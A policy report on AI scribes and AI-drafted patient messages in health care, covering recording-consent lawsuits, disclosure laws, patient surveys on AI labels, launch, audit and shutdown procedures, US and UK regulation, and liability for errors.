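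Two more cases became public in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law that involves Abridge and Allegheny Health Network. The other concerns Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, where one person's consent is generally enough to record. A parent claims nobody told the family about the scribe and that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If the parent wins, hospitals in states with looser recording laws would also have to explain what vendors do with the data.

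No court appears to have decided whether any of these health systems broke the law. Early rulings about AI in customer calls have been mixed, according to Holland & Knight (2026). One important issue in California is whether an AI vendor counts as an outsider listening in or as a tool of the business, like a tape recorder. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case in which a federal judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a vendor is an outsider if it is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. Under that test, a contract that bars the vendor from training on recordings might help the hospital in court as well as protect patients.

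### Patients who fear being recorded

Some patients have more to lose from a recording than others. Mental health providers increasingly use AI to record sessions, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told reporters that "a record of someone’s lowest moments can be used against them". According to LAist, her examples included immigration matters, child custody, employment and security clearances.

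An immigrant without legal status might tell her doctor that she hurt her back at a job she isn't allowed to have. A careful doctor could write "back pain after lifting", but a recording of the visit would include the employer's name. HIPAA allows hospitals to give information to law enforcement in some circumstances, such as under a court order, so the clinic can't honestly promise that nobody else will ever hear the recording. It can promise to delete the recording quickly, after which it couldn't hand the recording over even under a court order.

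Such a patient may also find it hard to refuse. She may worry that the doctor will be annoyed or that she will have to wait longer. If she can't read the form, her signature is weak evidence of informed consent. A clinic can have a qualified interpreter explain the recording before it starts, then ask her to say in her own words who will receive it and what happens if she says no. The doctor should also offer to pause the recording when a sensitive subject comes up.

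Surveys may understate these fears. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after a visit and found that 73.6% would like the clinician to use the scribe again and 18.9% would not. Nearly 60% of respondents were 70 or older, and only 7.3% were Hispanic or Latino. People who distrust recording may also be less likely to answer a health system's survey. Even so, 18.9% is a large enough share that clinics need a routine for providing visits without the scribe.

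The clinic should count refusals by language and insurance to see whether under-served patients refuse more often. If they do, staff should not press them to agree. A refusal rate near zero would also be a warning sign, since it may mean staff are not really asking patients.

### Laws on telling patients about AI

Patients learn that a tool is in use when a clinician asks permission to record a visit, but they usually get no such sign when AI drafts a reply. California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

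The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments legislators made before the bill passed. It covers most draft replies when they are used as hospitals intend. For example, a nurse can read the draft about the dizzy patient's tablet and send it without disclosing that an AI wrote it, but the law requires a disclaimer if an unlicensed assistant sends the same draft without a clinician's review.

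AB 3030 does not define "reviewed", so it is unclear if a three-second glance would count. LexBlog reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics not to let review become a formality. The MedStar simulation supports that concern, since the faulty replies its physicians sent would probably have qualified for the exemption.

Texas, by contrast, has required providers since January 2026 to tell patients about their use of AI by the date they first provide the service or treatment, except in an emergency. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. Another Texas law requires practitioners to review AI-generated records. A notice at the start of care is simple to give, but a patient may not remember it when an AI-drafted reply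 arrives months later.

The AMA reports that Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws specifically about AI in mental health care. According to Holland & Knight, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026. A health system that works in several states may therefore find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

### Duke's experiment with labels

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested how patients react when they learn that AI drafted a reply. In late 2023, they sent surveys to 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Each survey showed an invented patient message about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, followed by a reply. Physicians wrote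 some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked and barely changed.

The researchers also varied what they told participants about who wrote the reply. They told some participants that a human had written it, others that an AI had, and the rest nothing. The label was sometimes false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

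| Reply | Participants satisfied |
|---|---|
| Written by AI | 85.0% |
| Written by physicians | 75.6% |
| Labelled as AI | 78.0% |
| Labelled as human | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |

On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for replies the AI had written, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The effect of the label did not clearly depend on who had really written the reply, so the two effects can simply be added. A labelled AI reply would then score about

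0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points

higher than an unlabelled reply by a physician. A clinic that adopts drafts and labels them honestly might therefore still have more satisfied patients than before.

Participants reacted to the label similarly whether the message was about a refill or a possible cancer. But the messages were hypothetical, and someone waiting for her own scan result may care more about who is writing to her. The respondents were also older, better educated and more often White than the committee members who did not respond. Cavalier and colleagues measured satisfaction but did not ask whether patients wanted to know about the AI, and a patient can be glad to have been told even if the label makes her like the message less.

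In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing the use of AI. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. This wording is short and reassuring, but misleading if an AI wrote nearly all the text and the doctor changed two words. "An AI drafted this message, and Dr. T. reviewed it" would be more accurate, though patients may like it less.

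### Whether to label reviewed drafts

Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. Labels could also prompt patients to question errors. If a reply tells the dizzy patient to stop a tablet she has never taken, she might dismiss it as her doctor's slip or assume she has forgotten something. She may be quicker to call and ask if she knows an AI wrote the draft.

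Trust is another reason to tell patients about AI. A patient who thanks her doctor for a kind message and later learns that software wrote it may doubt the next one, even the parts her doctor wrote. The drop in satisfaction at Duke was small and seems a poor reason to withhold this from patients.

The main argument against labels is that the clinician is responsible for the message. Doctors have long sent letters that assistants drafted or that came from templates, and patients rightly treat them as the doctor's own. A clinician who has checked every sentence has made the advice hers, and a label might suggest otherwise. A label could also give a careless clinician an excuse, and it might lead some patients who distrust AI to ignore sound advice, such as to go to the emergency department.

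Labels can also be uninformative. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that merely mentioning AI will mean little to patients, while a full explanation may overwhelm them. If every message carries the same label, patients will soon stop reading it. It is hard to decide when a label should apply, because a clinician may keep only one sentence of a draft, or write a different message that the draft still influenced.

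The arguments for telling patients about AI seem stronger, at least while clinicians miss so many errors. A clinic could explain its use of AI once on the portal, in the languages its patients read, and add a short label to any reply that keeps much of the AI draft. The label should tell the patient how to reach a person if something looks wrong. To find out whether these labels make patients safer, the clinic could add them to a random half of its replies and compare how often patients in each group report a mistake or fail to follow urgent advice.

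## Setting rules of use and monitoring after launch

Before a health system starts using a drafting tool, it should decide what would make it stop, because staff come to depend on these tools. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that about 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI scribe. Robert Wachter, UCSF's chair of medicine, thinks it "might lose a fair number of doctors" if it switched the scribe off.

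### What to exclude and who may send a reply

A clinic can start with messages in which a mistake would do little harm and add others as it gathers evidence. These rules are one cautious starting point.

| Message | Draft at launch? | Who may send the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments, directions, forms | Yes | Trained assistant |
| Refill of an unchanged medicine | Yes | Nurse or pharmacist, under the clinic's refill rules |
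| Routine test result | Yes | Nurse or clinician who has opened the result |
| New symptom or side effect | Only after a clinician has set the urgency | Nurse or clinician |
| Possible emergency or suicidal thoughts | No | Clinician, preferably by telephone |
| Language that no available reviewer can read | No | Clinician, with a qualified translator |

A message with two questions should follow the stricter of the two rules that apply. The patient who is dizzy from her new blood pressure tablet also asks about a blood test, but her message belongs in the fourth row because of the dizziness.

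Exclusions can widen health inequalities if nobody revisits them. A clinic that excludes Spanish messages from AI drafting for safety should set a date for testing Spanish drafts, or the exclusion may become permanent.

Clinics should not use an AI scribe in visits where anyone objects to the recording, so doctors need to stay in practice at taking their own notes. A University of Edinburgh review found that scribes perform very differently across settings, according to Medical Economics, so a scribe should pass a test in each specialty before that specialty starts using it.

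### From a sandbox to a staged launch

Staff can first try out prompts in a sandbox, a test system separate from the live EHR. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Johns Hopkins University with 6,941 messages from 497 patients. It cost at most about 4 cents a message to run. The team quickly found faults in the drafts, such as long, generic replies and replies that tended to assume a relative had written any message that mentioned a relative. But the sandbox held too little of each patient's record for reviewers to judge the drafts properly, and it had no demographic data for comparing groups.

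A silent trial comes closer to real use. The tool drafts a reply to every eligible message as it arrives, but the staff who answer can't see the drafts. Reviewers then compare the drafts with the replies staff sent. The LLM works from the record as it stands that day, so later test results can't leak into the draft. The trial also exposes practical faults, such as a template that fetches no laboratory results. Reviewers should read the messages the same day, because they have to act if they notice an emergency that staff have missed.

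In a silent trial of an AI scribe, the doctor writes her own note before anyone opens the draft. The trial still requires the patient's consent because the software records the visit.

The health system needs a staged launch to learn how clinicians behave once they see the drafts, because neither kind of silent trial shows this. The launch might begin with ten clinicians for a month, with a colleague reading every reply the same day, and then add two whole clinics. The second stage matters because the first users are usually volunteers, who may check drafts more carefully than their colleagues. The remaining clinicians can start in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. Ekstrom advises organisations to take baseline measurements and register their evaluation plans before launch, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

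### What to log

For each draft, the health system should keep:

- the versions of the model, prompt and template
- the parts of the record that the software fetched
- the draft and the final text
- who sent or signed it, and how long they had it open
- any correction, complaint or emergency visit that followed

If a draft omits an allergy, the log of the LLM's inputs shows whether the allergy was included in them. The log contains a lot of private information, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

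A Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments shows the value of keeping both the AI's output and the human decision. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A hospital that stores only final replies can't calculate how often its own reviewers change the outcome.

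### Why the share of drafts edited is a weak safety measure

Vendors can easily report how many drafts clinicians edit, but a fall in editing can mean either that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully.

| | Month 1 | Month 6, better drafts | Month 6, careless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 50 | 20 | 50 |
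| Serious errors corrected | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Serious errors sent | 20 | 8 | 40 |

The clinic sees the same fall in editing in both cases, but in one of them five times as many serious errors reach patients.

Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean bad drafts either. In the pilot at UC Davis, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their AI notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Yet Taylor and colleagues report that the ear, nose and throat doctors gave the top quality score to all 26 notes they rated. The samples were small, and the rated notes may not have been the ones measured for editing, but the doctors were probably changing the style more than correcting errors.

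Clinics can still use edits to decide when to look closer. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily and the share they leave untouched. If a doctor who used to change a tenth of each note suddenly changes nothing, the clinic should check some of that doctor's signed notes.

### A monthly sample with a stopping threshold

To measure safety, reviewers have to look for errors in the messages clinicians sent and the notes they signed. In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of AI-drafted notes had a potentially serious error. If doctors corrected about six in ten of those, about 2% of signed notes would still contain one.

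Each month, reviewers compare 200 randomly chosen signed notes with the recordings. At a rate of 2%, they would find four serious errors on average, but chance alone will produce more in some months. Suppose the health system pauses the tool if they find nine or more. The chance of a false alarm in any month is the chance of at least nine errors when the true rate is still 2%:

1 − Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.02, summing over *k* from 0 to 8

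Over a year of monthly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

The table compares three thresholds. The last two columns show how often each would detect a rise in the true rate from 2% to 5%.

| Errors that trigger a pause | False alarm in a month | False alarm in a year | Rise detected in one month | Rise detected within two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 46% | 79% | 95% |
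| 9 | 2.0% | 22% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 9% | 55% | 79% |

The best threshold depends on how much a pause would disrupt care. Pausing draft replies disrupts little, since clinicians in the early pilots wrote most replies themselves, so a low threshold makes sense. Pausing a scribe disrupts every clinic that relies on it, so the health system could first check another 200 notes and pause only if these also contain nine or more errors. This would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would catch a real rise to 5% on the first attempt only 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

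Even the single-sample rule might not detect a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 5% until the second month, and that rise would add 120 seriously wrong notes a month. Staff therefore need an easy way to report errors, and a single case of serious harm should trigger an immediate investigation. The threshold also detects only an increase in errors. At 2%, 80 signed notes a month already contain a serious error. To judge whether that is acceptable, the health system has to audit notes that doctors write without AI.

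The same reviewers should apply the same written standard every month, since a stricter reviewer can set off the alarm even if the notes haven't changed. At ten minutes a note, the work would take about 33 hours a month. Ekstrom suggests a lighter check, having clinicians write a brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI draft, which would also produce 200 comparisons from 4,000 notes. This spreads the work, but it relies on clinicians' memory, so it can't fully replace the recordings. Small practices could send samples with names removed to a shared review run by their specialty society.

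The same method works for replies, but reviewers need the patient's message and record instead of a recording. They should also review some replies that staff wrote without an AI draft.

### Reporting results by patient group

An overall threshold can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose interpreted visits make up 5% of the total, and 6% of their signed notes have a serious error, compared with 2% of the others. The overall rate would be

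0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.2%

which would rarely set off the alarm.

The health system therefore needs a separate sample from each important group, perhaps every quarter. If reviewers checked 150 notes from interpreted visits and 150 from others, they might find nine errors in the first set and three in the second. That gap could be due to chance, so they should repeat the sample before drawing a firm conclusion. In the meantime, doctors could write their own notes for interpreted visits and keep using the scribe for other visits.

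Ekstrom proposes that, at a minimum, such reports give the error rates, the time saved after accounting for corrections, and patients' experience for each group, along with the sample size and margin of uncertainty. The main groupings are language, use of an interpreter, accent where reviewers can identify it, and self-reported race, ethnicity, age and gender. Reporting time saved by group would show, for example, whether correcting notes uses up the time saved for doctors with many Spanish-speaking patients.

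### Updates and shutdowns

The contract should require notice of any model change, a version number and the option to go back to the old model. The hospital can then run both versions on a saved set of messages. Suppose the old model makes serious errors in 12 of 300 drafts and the new one in nine, with only three drafts wrong in both versions. The new model has then fixed nine drafts but introduced serious errors in six others. Reviewers should read those six before approving the update, particularly if they all concern urgent messages.

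The hospital should also retest when it changes the prompt, the template or the patient groups it includes. After a major update, it should recheck how well clinicians review the drafts.

Besides the monthly threshold, good reasons to switch a tool off include a serious injury linked to a draft, an unannounced model change, a privacy breach, and a fault that stops the log from working. The hospital can often switch off only the part that failed, such as drafts about test results. It should then use the log to find every reply or note from the faulty version and contact patients who may have received bad advice.

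Each task needs a named person, and the person who can stop the tool shouldn't have to wait for a committee to meet.

| Who | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | Decision to launch, money for audits, time for clinicians to review drafts |
| Safety lead on call | Switching the tool off, at any hour |
| Head of each clinic | Exclusions and permission to send drafts |
| Audit team that did not choose the product | Monthly sample and results by group |
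| IT staff | Templates, logs and version records |
| Vendor | Notice of changes, reports of known errors, repairs |
| Clinician | Reading each draft and reporting errors |

The last duty is hard to enforce. UCSF, for instance, has no technical check that a doctor has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics.

### US rules after the changes of 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. But Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in 2016. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), such software has to meet four conditions:

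- It does not analyse medical images or signals from devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement but kept its interpretation of the law. It still reads the third condition as calling for a list of options, but it does not plan to enforce this when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It may also choose not to regulate, for example, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, if a clinician reviews the draft. The FDA still considers software for time-critical decisions to fail the fourth condition. The guidance describes the agency's thinking and creates no enforceable duties, as Greenberg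 Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes.

Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address AI and leaves the status of many documentation tools unclear. A scribe that only writes up what people said is probably an administrative tool. A tool that drafts replies telling patients whether a symptom can wait looks more like decision support, perhaps time-critical. A tool that sent such advice without clinician review could not rely on the exemption, which covers only recommendations to professionals.

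Federal certification rules for EHR software are also loosening. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and test results. A rule called HTI-5 will remove that requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

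According to Nonalgorithmic, the certification office argued that clinicians rarely opened this information and that collecting it discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. That objection is persuasive because those staff need test results before they buy a tool and a record to compare its later performance with. It was never clear that every drafting tool counted as predictive, but hospitals can use the 31 items as a checklist for their contracts. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor declining performance.

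The office cited the federal anti-discrimination rule as a remaining safeguard when it defended HTI-5. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A draft that gives medical advice could well count as decision support.

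Checking the inputs would not be enough, because gender gaps persisted in the MIT tests even after the researchers removed every gender marker. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are, and comparing results by patient group is the best way to find a violation. The regulation also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential, which would cover many translated replies about treatment.

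### The Joint Commission and British guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued nonbinding guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

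The Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it assesses how an organisation governs AI, not individual products. A certified hospital may therefore have good procedures and still use an AI scribe that omits allergies from notes.

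British authorities treat AI scribes more strictly. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it. Software that summarises is likely to count as a medical device, which the supplier has to register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The organisation using the scribe also has to prepare its own clinical safety case, a documented argument that it has found and controlled the hazards.

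Registration is limited evidence that a product is accurate. Manufacturers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, generally declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements, and the MHRA does not test accuracy first. The rules may also change, because in September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. British buyers should therefore check a product's current status and the risk class its supplier claims.

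### Who is liable for a mistake

Suppose a draft tells a dizzy patient that her blood test was normal and that she should drink more water, when her sodium is very low. A nurse sends the draft, and the patient has a seizure.

Under general American negligence law, the nurse could be liable if a reasonable nurse would have opened the test result. The fact that an AI wrote the sentence would not be a defence. The same principle applies to a doctor who signs a note. In Texas, doctors who use AI for diagnosis have a specific duty to review the records it generates, and some lawyers think the law covers any AI-assisted note, according to Medical Economics.

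The hospital would usually be liable for its employee's negligence. It could also be liable for its own, for example if it knew that the template didn't fetch laboratory results, or if it gave nurses too little time to check drafts. Audits can provide evidence of what the hospital knew, which might tempt it not to measure errors, but failing to measure them would also be hard to defend. State laws sometimes keep internal safety reviews out of court, so hospitals should take legal advice on how to set up their audits.

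Holding the vendor liable is harder. The patient would have to show that the software was defective or that the vendor was careless, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under liability law. The vendor would argue that it supplied a draft for a professional to check. Its contract with the hospital may also limit what the hospital can recover from it.

Much of the legal risk therefore falls on the clinician, who is least able to fix the tool. A nurse reviewing drafts can't change the model or the template, and because she sees one draft at a time, she can't tell whether the tool has made the same mistake in 50 other replies. The vendor and the hospital can see the pattern and correct it for everyone, but they have less reason to do so if clinicians usually take the blame.

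It is reasonable to keep some responsibility with the clinician, because she can open the record, may know the patient, and is the last person who can stop the message. If she bore no responsibility, she might check even less. But most physicians in the MedStar simulation missed each planted error, which suggests that responsibility alone doesn't make people good at finding mistakes.

Hospitals can divide responsibility for errors more sensibly through contracts and employment policies. The nurse would be responsible for an error that was obvious from a result she should have opened and had time to open. The hospital would cover claims caused by its templates or staffing, and the vendor would compensate the hospital for errors caused by a model change it had not announced. The log of versions and fetched data would help them work out which of these had happened.
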